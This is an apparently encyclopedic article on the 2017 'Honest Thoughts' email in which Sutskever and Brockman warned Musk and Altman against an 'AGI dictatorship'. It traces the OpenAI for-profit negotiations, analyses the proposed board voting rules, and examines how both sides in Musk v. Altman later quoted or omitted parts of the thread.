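# The 2017 "AGI dictatorship" email from Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman to Elon Musk and Sam Altman

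## The 2017 talks on turning OpenAI into a for-profit company

On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent an email titled "Honest Thoughts" to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, their co-founders at the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI. They warned that the for-profit company the four were negotiating could give Musk sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), wrote of the need to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and questioned Altman's motives. People still argue over the email because Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 as filed too late. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that the verdict left the dispute about the mission unresolved.

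Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work. OpenAI (2025) used much the same definition in its counterclaims against Musk. Nobody had built such a system in 2017, but the founders thought one might exist fairly soon, and the terms they were bargaining over make sense only given that expectation.

### The founders, and the rival they feared

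OpenAI grew out of an email that Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from the lawsuit and from OpenAI's own posts. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, joined the project. So did Brockman, who became chief technology officer, and Sutskever, a Google researcher who came to lead OpenAI's research.

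In December 2015 the four launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Musk as a co-chair of the board. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and told the others he would cover whatever nobody else gave. He donated $38 million, according to Local News Matters. A few weeks before the launch, he had told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be a better structure.

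Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, was the go-between for much of his 2017 negotiation with OpenAI. Musk was hard to reach, and Brockman testified in 2026 that he and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon", according to Piedmont Exedra. Some of the evidence about Musk's terms is therefore secondhand and deserves more caution than his own emails.

Musk was worried about a rival, DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company led by Demis Hassabis. On 22 February 2016, answering a question from Brockman about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for this claim about DeepMind's philosophy. Two months later, in response to a query from the New York Times, he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person".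 Brockman and Sutskever held him to much the same standard in September 2017.

By December 2016 Musk feared that OpenAI was too slow to catch DeepMind. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, according to an email among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

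### Why the nonprofit ran short of money

Money became the issue in the summer of 2017 because OpenAI needed more computing power, or "compute". On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a long email arguing that neural networks had always been the right idea and had lacked only the hardware. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers struggle to keep the whole problem in their heads during longer runs, and if a run is shorter they just use a bigger model. The speed of their computers therefore limits what they can discover. Until very recently nobody could join many GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) to speed up a single experiment, so a university could keep pace with Google. Now that engineers could do this, whoever had the most chips had the advantage.

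Based on this, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in purchases and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He also wanted it to grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020 and to seek exclusive access to the best new chips, among which he considered those of the startup Cerebras far ahead of the rest. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk was then giving about $5 million a quarter, according to an exhibit that The Verge describes. At that rate, a year of his donations would have paid for the 5,000 GPUs and little else, and $10 billion would have taken 500 years.

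The email was a pitch to a donor, and some of its forecasts were far too optimistic. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His forecast about compute was more accurate. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-1, from 2018. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI said the founders had estimated that they would need billions of dollars a year, well above Sutskever's total for hardware in July 2017. Both sums far exceeded anything the nonprofit had raised.

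Within a day, the discussion had moved from chips to OpenAI's legal form. Musk met Brockman on 13 July to discuss, among other things, a merger with Cerebras. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a text message in which Brockman told Zilis that Musk had said a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Sutskever's regular update to Musk listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks.

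On 21 July, Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and suggested that China's determination to obtain OpenAI's work was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed three stages in reply: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date.

On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat one of the world's best players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game. Musk wrote to the other three that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step, and called the win "the triggering event."

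### The terms, from late August to mid-September

Zilis talked with Brockman and Sutskever during the last weekend of August. Just after midnight on 28 August, she sent Musk a memo summarizing the conversation as seven unanswered questions. She added that she was not advocating any of it.

The first question was whether Musk required absolute control at the start, or would accept some way of overruling him if everyone else disagreed. The second was how long his control would last. On this, Zilis wrote that *the* non-negotiable point was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power had to be distributed after an initial two or three years, whatever happened to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.

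Three more questions were how many hours Musk would give, what he would do with them, and how his hours would relate to his control. Brockman and Sutskever would accept less time with less control, or more time with more control, but not less time with more control. The last two questions were how to split the shares and how much money to raise. Brockman leaned towards an equal split, but Zilis told Musk she disagreed with Brockman. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million.

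Zilis also guessed at a deal that would satisfy them. Musk could have "near full control" for five to ten hours a week, with an emergency override and a firm end to his control after two or three years. On this evidence, Brockman and Sutskever were ready in August to let Musk run the company, but wanted a guarantee that he would stop. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, observed that control was their big sticking point. In the memo, their concern is more specific: how long his control would last and whether anyone could enforce its end.

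Musk replied seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote, and asked Zilis to encourage the two to start a company. That month his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, told him he had withheld the usual quarterly donation to OpenAI, and Musk told Birchall to keep withholding it.

The talks resumed anyway. Musk wanted more than half of the equity. In a text exchange on 4 September, either Zilis or Brockman told the other that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60%. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. The trial exhibits are consistent with that range. That month Birchall sent Musk a table of shareholdings that, he wrote, Sutskever and Brockman were proposing: 51.20% for Musk, 11.01% for each of the other three founders, and a little under 16% for everyone else. The pair had conceded Musk a majority, but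 each was also asking for a stake more than a fifth the size of his, about double what Zilis had thought would satisfy them. Musk replied to one of their proposals that September that they were "pushing too hard".

Musk gave different reasons for wanting so much. According to OpenAI, he told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* reports his testimony that he was providing the vast majority of the capital and had to make sure the company went in the right direction. The two reasons are compatible, though only the second has much to do with OpenAI's mission.

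According to OpenAI, Musk also said that he would need to be CEO. Musk testified that he remembered talk of being co-chair with Altman but did not recall who was to be CEO. The "Honest Thoughts" email, written days after the discussion, supports OpenAI's account, because in it Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk of his reason for wanting the post. They also asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him, so both men were candidates.

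*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk and Altman were competing for Brockman's and Sutskever's support by late August, and that Brockman saw the Tesla cars Musk had just given his co-founders as an attempt to butter them up. Wink's notes on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* say that Brockman and Sutskever chose Altman as their preferred leader. Even if they did, they had reservations about both him and Musk when they wrote their email on 20 September.

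OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says the others were surprised when, during a discussion of succession, Musk talked about his children controlling AGI. Altman told the jury that Musk had not thought about it much but said "maybe I should pass it to my children", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit. Even as an offhand remark, it was a poor answer to people who had asked for a guarantee that power would be shared.

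The legal form caused far less trouble. According to notes OpenAI has published of a September call, Musk said they had to get from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American business corporation. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Sutskever worried that a C-corp would not be "beholden" to the mission and preferred a new entity that was. Musk agreed, and said that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up and that the nonprofit should still exist in some form.

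Musk then texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the B-corp "as I promised Greg and Ilya". On 15 September Birchall registered a Delaware public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI later presented this to the court as Musk starting to carry out his plan for control. The text message and the call notes suggest the move was more cooperative, since at least two of the other founders knew that a company was coming and wanted it.

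### What the board rules would have done

The argument over control centred on the board of directors. The fullest statement of Musk's terms is an email he sent to Sutskever, copied to Brockman, at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September. Sutskever had suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have given Musk enough votes to block the others but not to outvote them. Musk asked instead that the holders of the first round of preferred shares, overwhelmingly Musk himself, appoint four directors, and that the common shareholders elect three, who in practice would be the other founders. This would have given him a majority, as he acknowledged. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly".

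Musk's control would shrink as the board grew. New lead investors would bring directors, and independent members would join, up to a rough target of twelve members, or more probably sixteen. On a board of sixteen, Musk's four appointees would make up a quarter, which he called his minimum comfort level. He and the other founders would together hold seven votes, short of a majority. He thought that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose.

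The difficulty is how the board would reach that point, because Musk proposed that adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

| Directors | Musk's appointees | Their share | Votes needed to add a director | Votes enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 | 2 |

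Adding one director would have ended Musk's majority, so "quickly" was a fair description of what could happen. But adding that eighth director required six of the seven votes, and the three other founders had only three, so at least three of Musk's four appointees would have had to vote for it. If two of them refused, the board would stay at seven and Musk would keep his majority indefinitely.

The same rule protected Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Any two of them could have stopped Musk from packing the board with allies, and his four appointees could not have removed any of the three by themselves. But a stalemate would have left Musk in control of the board.

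Musk did not expect to fill his four seats immediately, which complicates the vote count. If he had sat alone with the other three members, his single vote could not have stopped them from adding someone, though he could always have filled his empty seats first. He also set no date by which the board had to grow and did not oblige anyone to enlarge it. Zilis's memo had included a request for that kind of commitment, but Musk offered only an expectation that the board would grow.

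Musk's email was also a rough sketch. He told Sutskever that he was "super tired", that the plan seemed approximately right, and that board votes were almost never close enough for any of this to matter. Lawyers might well have added a timetable. The exhibits that the court released on 29 and 30 April 2026, as The Verge describes them, add details about the equity for September 2017 but contain no later version of the board rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, Musk described much the same arrangement at the trial, with four seats for him on a board of twelve and one for each of the others, and told jurors that he meant his majority stake to dilute quickly.

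Altman's position in these weeks is the least clear of the four. Musk ended his text about creating the B-corp with "Still no word from Sam Altman btw". He later testified that Altman at first said he supported the proposal and then, as Musk understood it, turned Brockman and Sutskever against it. This may be partly true, since the two men credited Altman in their email with standing his ground on long-term control when they had not. But they had already told Zilis before the end of August that no one person could keep absolute control of AGI, and she passed this on to Musk within days.

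## The email of 20 September 2017 and the end of the talks

Sutskever sent "Honest Thoughts" from his own account at 2:08 p.m. on 20 September, five days after Birchall registered the new company. He and Brockman addressed it to Musk and Altman, and copied Zilis and Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller. Musk had good reason to think the deal was nearly done. He had ended his 13 September email about the board by praising the quality of the discussion and saying he had "a really good feeling about this".

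### What Sutskever and Brockman wrote

Sutskever and Brockman wrote that if the project succeeded, their conversation with Musk and Altman would turn out to have been the highest-stakes conversation the world had ever seen. They said that the day before, while considering their final commitment, they had realized that they had made a mistake by not raising several important concerns with either man. They had been afraid of harming the relationship, having the two men think less of them, and losing them as partners.

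Sutskever and Brockman began by telling Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been careless in thinking about what control of the company would mean for the world, because it had seemed "so hubristic" to take success seriously.

Sutskever and Brockman expected any purchase of the chip startup Cerebras to go through Tesla, and asked why OpenAI could not buy it directly. Tesla has a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns, which might not suit OpenAI's mission. They also worried about their own ability to stand up to Musk. They thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to him, and that they were much worse at this. As evidence, they said that during the negotiation they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under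 the rug" while Altman stood his ground.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Altman had always had an answer when they were stuck, and acknowledged that they did not know themselves how decisions about structure would play out. But they said they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimize. They meant that they did not know what he wanted. They asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him, saying that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals", which they did not specify.

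Last, Sutskever and Brockman admitted their own failings. They had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and they hadn't worried about control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The admission is good evidence because it reflected badly on the two men and they had little reason to invent it. It also counts against any account in which they put the mission first throughout.

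They closed by asking all four founders to meet that same day.

### The argument to Musk

Sutskever and Brockman did not define "AGI dictatorship". From the context, they meant one person holding unchecked power through control of AGI. Put in order, their argument is:

1. The proposed structure gives Musk a path to sole control of AGI.
2. His conduct in the talks suggests that he would keep that control, whatever he intends now.
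3. The others' power to quit will lose its force as AGI gets closer.
4. Some other structure could avoid the danger.
5. The founders should therefore reject this one.

The argument also relied on Musk's own fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him of this fear and said they shared it. Musk could hardly object to a standard he had applied to DeepMind since 2015.

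The board terms of 13 September support the claim that Musk had a path to control. His appointees could have stopped the board from growing, and until it grew, the other founders could not have outvoted him on what to do with AGI. "Absolute" control is an exaggeration, though, because he could not have removed the other founders from the board by himself. The claim also depends on this company being the one to build AGI and on no government stepping in, although Brockman's own plan in July had ended with a "government project".

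The prediction about Musk's behaviour is the weakest step in the email's argument. Sutskever and Brockman supported it with one example. Musk had said that he needed to be CEO so that everyone would know he was in charge, and also that he hated being CEO. This suggests that he cared a lot about visible authority, but it does not show that he would hold on to power years later. Someone who puts up most of the money may want control at the start for ordinary reasons.

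Better evidence came out in 2026. In January, OpenAI wrote that Musk had said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. In May, Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, Bloomberg Government reported. If Altman's account is right, it largely justifies the prediction, but both accounts come from parties Musk was suing.

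However, the argument does not depend on the prediction. Sutskever and Brockman objected to what the rules would allow, a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". Even if Musk was entirely sincere, he might later have changed his mind, or died and left his shares to someone else. If the harm is grave enough and avoidable, its possibility is a reason to choose different rules.

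Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to AGI. Musk was probably right at the time, since their leaving clearly mattered to him. He demanded "a firm commitment to stay" in his reply that afternoon.

It is harder to say whether employees' leverage would have lasted. In 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, removed Altman as CEO, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Employees acting together could evidently still force a reversal, even though the company was far larger than in 2017. But OpenAI did not have AGI in 2023. AGI could presumably do much of the work of AI researchers, so whoever controlled it would have less to fear from a walkout. This is the best support for Sutskever and Brockman's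 claim, though they did not make the point themselves.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote that "we can create some other structure that avoids this possibility", but they did not describe one. They could have repeated their August request for a guaranteed end to Musk's control. They also did not discuss the risk that Musk might not fund a structure he disliked, although the nonprofit could not afford the computers it wanted. Nor did they ask whether different rules might give the same power to Altman, whose judgement they did not fully trust either.

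Musk's best answer was that he meant his majority to be temporary, as he had already said. Sutskever and Brockman accepted that this was his "current intent", but his board terms set no deadline for ending the majority, so they could still worry that he might change his mind. A deadline in the contract would have addressed that worry. The two sides already roughly agreed on timing, since Musk expected to lose his majority soon and the others wanted it to end within three years, but nobody proposed a deadline in the emails of 20 September.

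### Whether the concern was new

Sutskever and Brockman's claim that they had not raised their concerns with Musk or Altman is not quite right. Zilis's memo of 28 August had already passed on their objection to one person controlling AGI, and it had annoyed Musk. They may have meant that they had never told him themselves. They may also have had other concerns in mind, such as Altman's motives, which the memo did not mention.

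Sutskever and Brockman admitted that "we didn't push on the control" because they were content with their equity. They had probably raised the issue of control through Zilis in August, let it drop while the four negotiated over shares and board seats, and returned to it when they had to commit. For Musk, an objection that had irritated him three weeks earlier was now holding up a company that, in his view, he had just created because he had promised it to them.

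### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17 p.m., nine minutes after Sutskever's email. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He added, "Discussions are over."

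Musk questioned Sutskever and Brockman's loyalty, fearing that they would use his donations to prepare their own company and then leave. He did not respond to their argument about dictatorship or their request for a meeting. His threat to stop funding OpenAI changed less than it seemed to, because Birchall had been withholding the quarterly donation since August.

At 3:08 p.m. Musk added that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", because that was no longer on the table. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that Musk was incensed and would not take part in a for-profit that he could not control. That may well describe his motive, but by mid-afternoon he had also withdrawn his own offer and was telling them to stay with the nonprofit or leave.

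Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He said nothing in the thread about the questions they had asked him.

On 22 September Zilis sent Musk two reports. At 9:50 a.m. she wrote that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". Musk replied "Ok".

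In her second report, at 5:54 p.m., Zilis wrote that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit and go on supporting it, but had "lost a lot of trust with Greg and Ilya". The rest of the report suggests that he trusted them less, although the phrase could also mean that they had stopped trusting him. Altman had found their messaging inconsistent and at times childish. He had told them he needed to step away for ten days to work out how far he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. In their email two days before the report, Sutskever and Brockman had asked whether they could trust him. Zilis was relaying a conversation, so the report's wording may be hers.

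Altman also disagreed with the pair about how much OpenAI could raise in donations. They believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while he saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He mentioned one possible large donor, "Holden", who was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million, though the donor had made no firm commitment. Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, identifies him as Holden Karnofsky, a leader in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Altman was glad that almost everyone at OpenAI had now heard that the for-profit was not happening, and he wanted them to get back to work.

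### Where the published copies differ

The copy of the exchange that OpenAI put on its website in December 2024 does not match the transcriptions of the court file. Two of those transcriptions, *OpenAI Email Archives* and *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, have the same times and wording. The latter comes from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes emails from public records.

| Detail | Transcriptions of the court file | OpenAI's website |
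|---|---|---|
| What the authors were considering on 19 September | "our final commitment given the non-solicit agreement" | "our final commitment (even the non-solicit agreement)" |
| Musk's "final straw" message | 20 September, 2:17 p.m. | 20 September, 2:17 p.m. |
| Musk's follow-up | 20 September, 3:08 p.m. | 20 September, 2:17 p.m. |
| Altman's reply | 21 September, 9:17 a.m. | 20 September, 2:17 p.m. |

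The times OpenAI gives for the messages are hard to believe, since they show Musk and Altman sending three in the same minute. This looks like a copying error, but it makes Altman appear to give up on the for-profit at once, when he had a night to think about it.

The difference in wording about the non-solicit agreement, a promise not to recruit an organization's staff after leaving it, slightly changes the meaning. If the word is "given", the agreement seems to be part of what made the commitment so final, because the two could still leave but could not take a team with them. That would have weakened the power to quit that Musk had told them to rely on. If the word is "even", the agreement is just one more thing they were considering accepting.

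The argument about control is the same in both versions. Field's account of the trial exhibit quotes the warning to Musk and the questions to Altman in the same words, but it gives no times and does not quote the non-solicit phrase.

### Tesla, Musk's departure and the capped-profit company

All four founders now said they supported the nonprofit, but it was still short of money. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk would accept as a commitment: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some period, and a non-solicit agreement. The two men never agreed to these terms. They doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough, and worried that Musk could start a competitor anyway. Brockman wrote in private notes in November that he and Sutskever still wanted a public benefit corporation.

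A few weeks after the October offer, Musk told them it was a happy accident that the for-profit had failed, since it could never have raised enough money. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says the merger would have immediately brought a budget of a billion dollars, fifty times what Musk had been giving in a year, and that this would then have grown exponentially. The team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman's objection about Cerebras also applied to the merger, on a larger scale, because Tesla would own the whole laboratory and not just a supplier of chips.

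The founders looked for money elsewhere, and in January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says the offering was meant to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk backed the idea in the middle of the month. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about it. By 31 January Musk was against it, and wrote that it would lead to a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

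In the same email Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could see no way forward without a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. If nothing changed, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla the previous June, agreed that OpenAI could not compete with Google on its current funding and suggested a "for-profit pivot". That evening Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI, but wrote that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit because their duty should be to humanity.

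Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and held a farewell meeting with the staff on the 20th. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to pursue the billions of dollars a year they needed and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. Altman testified that Musk's departure was a morale boost for employees who had disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But he also told jurors that it raised questions about funding and that people wondered whether Musk would take revenge.

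Later in 2018, OpenAI publicly promised in its Charter, a statement of principles, not to enable any use of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This promise is close to the worry in "Honest Thoughts", but it covers how people use the technology, not how much of OpenAI one person may own or how many directors one person may appoint. It also leaves OpenAI to judge what "unduly" means.

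OpenAI settled the question of its structure in March 2019, when it announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that Microsoft's returns were capped at 100 times that investment, or $100 billion, and that it got no seat on the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI, Musk turned down an offer of equity and did not object to the plan, but asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

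The capped-profit company was a version of the "other structure" that Sutskever and Brockman had mentioned but not described in September 2017. Under Musk's terms, the largest investor would have appointed most of the directors, whereas the 2019 arrangement allowed Microsoft to invest a billion dollars without appointing any. The safeguard was now the nonprofit's board, which would work only if its directors were willing and able to overrule the chief executive, who by then was Altman.

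## Publication in 2024 and the two sides' readings

"Honest Thoughts" stayed private for seven years, until Musk's lawyers attached the whole exchange to a court filing on 14 November 2024. They offered it as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had promised him they would keep the company a nonprofit. The exchange also included Sutskever and Brockman's warning that Musk could become a dictator.

### How the email came out

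Musk first sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. He accused them of breaking a "Founding Agreement", his name for a commitment to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and not for profit. The state *Complaint* (2024) cited emails from 2015 and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation as the basis for this agreement. It also quoted two messages from September 2017: Musk's demand that the others leave or continue with the nonprofit, and Altman's enthusiastic reply. It described the earlier messages only as "a series of communications over several weeks". Part of the exchange was public more than eight months before the email that Musk was answering became public.

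OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March with a post by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. They wrote that Musk had wanted a majority of the equity, "initial board control" and the job of CEO, and that they had refused because no individual should have "absolute control" of OpenAI. They added that he had withheld funding during the talks, and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered salaries and operating costs in the meantime. Their reason for refusing Musk's terms was close to the argument of "Honest Thoughts", but they did not mention that email. They cited four other emails, none from September 2017.

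OpenAI may have held the email back because quoting it would have revealed Sutskever and Brockman's doubts about Altman less than four months after the board had fired him and he had returned. The company may also have thought that four emails were enough.

Musk withdrew the state suit in June, a day before a scheduled hearing. He gave no reason (Robins-Early, 2024, *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI*). On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court.

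The email became public in November, when Musk expanded the federal suit. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) ran to 107 pages and 26 claims. It added as plaintiffs Zilis, who had received a copy of "Honest Thoughts" in 2017, and xAI, the AI company Musk had founded in 2023. The email thread was Exhibit 13 to a declaration by Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff. The complaint incorporated all of Toberoff's exhibits by reference, so it formally included the email's accusation against Musk.

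Musk then asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting more fully into a for-profit company. OpenAI opposed this request on 13 December and reprinted the thread on its website the same day, with commentary.

### Musk's reading

In Musk's account, Altman and Brockman wanted to turn a charity into a moneymaking business in 2017 and pressed him to agree. He got fed up and told them to either go off on their own or continue with the nonprofit. They chose the nonprofit, and he kept donating because he believed them. His lawyers put these later donations at $10,275,000, on top of the rent and overheads he paid for OpenAI's office. They argued that Altman and Brockman had never meant what they said, citing the coin offering that Altman proposed four months later.

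Musk's lawyers changed how they used Altman's one-sentence reply. In February they listed it among the times Altman and Brockman had reaffirmed the Founding Agreement. In the federal *Complaint* of August they called it a lie and alleged that Altman had wanted a for-profit all along, as long as he ran it. The two uses are compatible because claims for breach of contract and fraud both require a promise, and fraud also requires that the speaker did not intend to keep it.

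In their November paragraphs on September 2017, the lawyers left out the warning about control and Musk's follow-up message, in which he took "what was discussed before" off the table. Without these passages, a reader would assume that Musk had opposed any for-profit. The lawyers had said so more directly in August, writing that Musk "rebuffed Altman's proposal" to turn OpenAI into one. This is misleading because Musk had bargained for a majority stake in a for-profit and ended the talks only after Sutskever and Brockman objected to his terms.

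The lawyers also misquoted Musk. They had him complaining that he was a fool providing free funding "to a start-up", but in the thread he wrote "for you to create a startup", meaning a company of Sutskever and Brockman's own. The altered wording sounds like an objection to OpenAI itself becoming a startup, which supports the lawsuit much better. The change may have been a slip, although the lawyers had used nearly the same wording in February, when the public could not check it, and repeated it in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), six months after releasing the original.

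Musk's argument does not fail just because he once wanted a for-profit. He could have wanted one until 20 September and then donated because the others told him they would stay a nonprofit. But the assurances were weak. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but did not say for how long or rule anything out. Brockman's assurance reached Musk through Zilis, as did a second one from Altman. Zilis was suing OpenAI by the time the lawyers cited her reports, but she wrote them seven years earlier, when she had no legal case to support.

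The donations are also ambiguous. According to his lawyers, Musk gave more than $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and more than $44 million in all by September 2020. Local News Matters put the total at $38 million. After the assurances, he gave $10,275,000, which is about $3.4 million a year and less than a quarter of his lawyers' total. Musk had said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman never agreed to the terms that Zilis brought them that October, but Musk still gave money, though much less than before. This suggests that the assurances mattered less to him than his lawyers claimed.

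### OpenAI's reading

In its December post, OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit and had created one. According to the post, he questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, and he and the others agreed on a for-profit in the summer of 2017. He then demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of CEO. The others refused because giving one person control over OpenAI and its technology would have gone against the mission. Musk left, told them they would fail, and later started a competitor. OpenAI concluded that he should compete in the marketplace rather than in court.

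Musk's emails and the registration of the new company strongly support the claim that he wanted a for-profit. OpenAI also conceded that it "came close to accepting Elon's terms", which is consistent with Sutskever and Brockman's admission that they had neglected the question of control.

OpenAI's account of the refusal is less accurate. It wrote that "we rejected Elon's terms" and introduced passages from the email with "As we told him", but the email came from Sutskever and Brockman. Altman, who was running OpenAI in 2024, had received the email, which criticized him as well as Musk. Sutskever had left the company in May 2024. The two men also did not flatly reject Musk's terms. They asked for a meeting that day and hoped to keep working with him, and Musk withdrew the offer an hour later.

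OpenAI had also strengthened its claim about what Musk wanted. In March it wrote that he had asked for "initial board control", and in December it wrote "absolute control". Its commentary quoted his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but left out the words that followed, "this will change quickly". OpenAI had a fair argument, since his board rules could have let him keep his majority indefinitely, but it should still have quoted the rest of the sentence.

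Similarly, OpenAI's timeline says that Musk, in his email of 31 January 2018, predicted certain failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. But in that email he also named expanding OpenAI as an option, which he said would need "a major increase in funds donated". This helps Musk, because it shows that four months after the talks he could still imagine OpenAI relying on donations. Within days, however, he endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla as the only path with any hope of matching Google.

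OpenAI reprinted all four messages of the "Honest Thoughts" thread in full, but its commentary did not mention the doubts about Altman, including the question about his political goals. The table compares that commentary with the paragraphs on September 2017 in Musk's November complaint.

| Passage in the thread | Musk's lawyers | OpenAI's commentary |
|---|---|---|
| The warning that Musk could gain absolute control | Omitted | Quoted |
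| The aim of avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" | Omitted | Quoted |
| The doubts about Altman's judgement and motives | Omitted | Omitted |
| The authors' admission that money had driven their decisions | Omitted | Omitted |
| Musk's demand that they leave or continue as a nonprofit | Quoted | Omitted |
| "Discussions are over" | Quoted | Quoted |
| Musk's withdrawal of the earlier terms | Omitted | Quoted |
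| Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit | Quoted | Omitted |

OpenAI understandably did not dwell on the doubts about Altman, its chief executive. Musk's lawyers had more reason to mention them, since they were accusing him of deceit. But Sutskever and Brockman raised these doubts after accusing Musk of wanting too much power, and quoting the doubts would have drawn attention to the rest of the email.

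### How journalists and AI safety readers took it

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, treated the doubts about Altman as the main news. Its article *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* opens with Brockman and Sutskever's "serious concerns" about him, then turns to their similar concerns about Musk. Sutskever and other board members had tried to remove Altman in 2023, so early signs of distrust were an obvious thing to look for.

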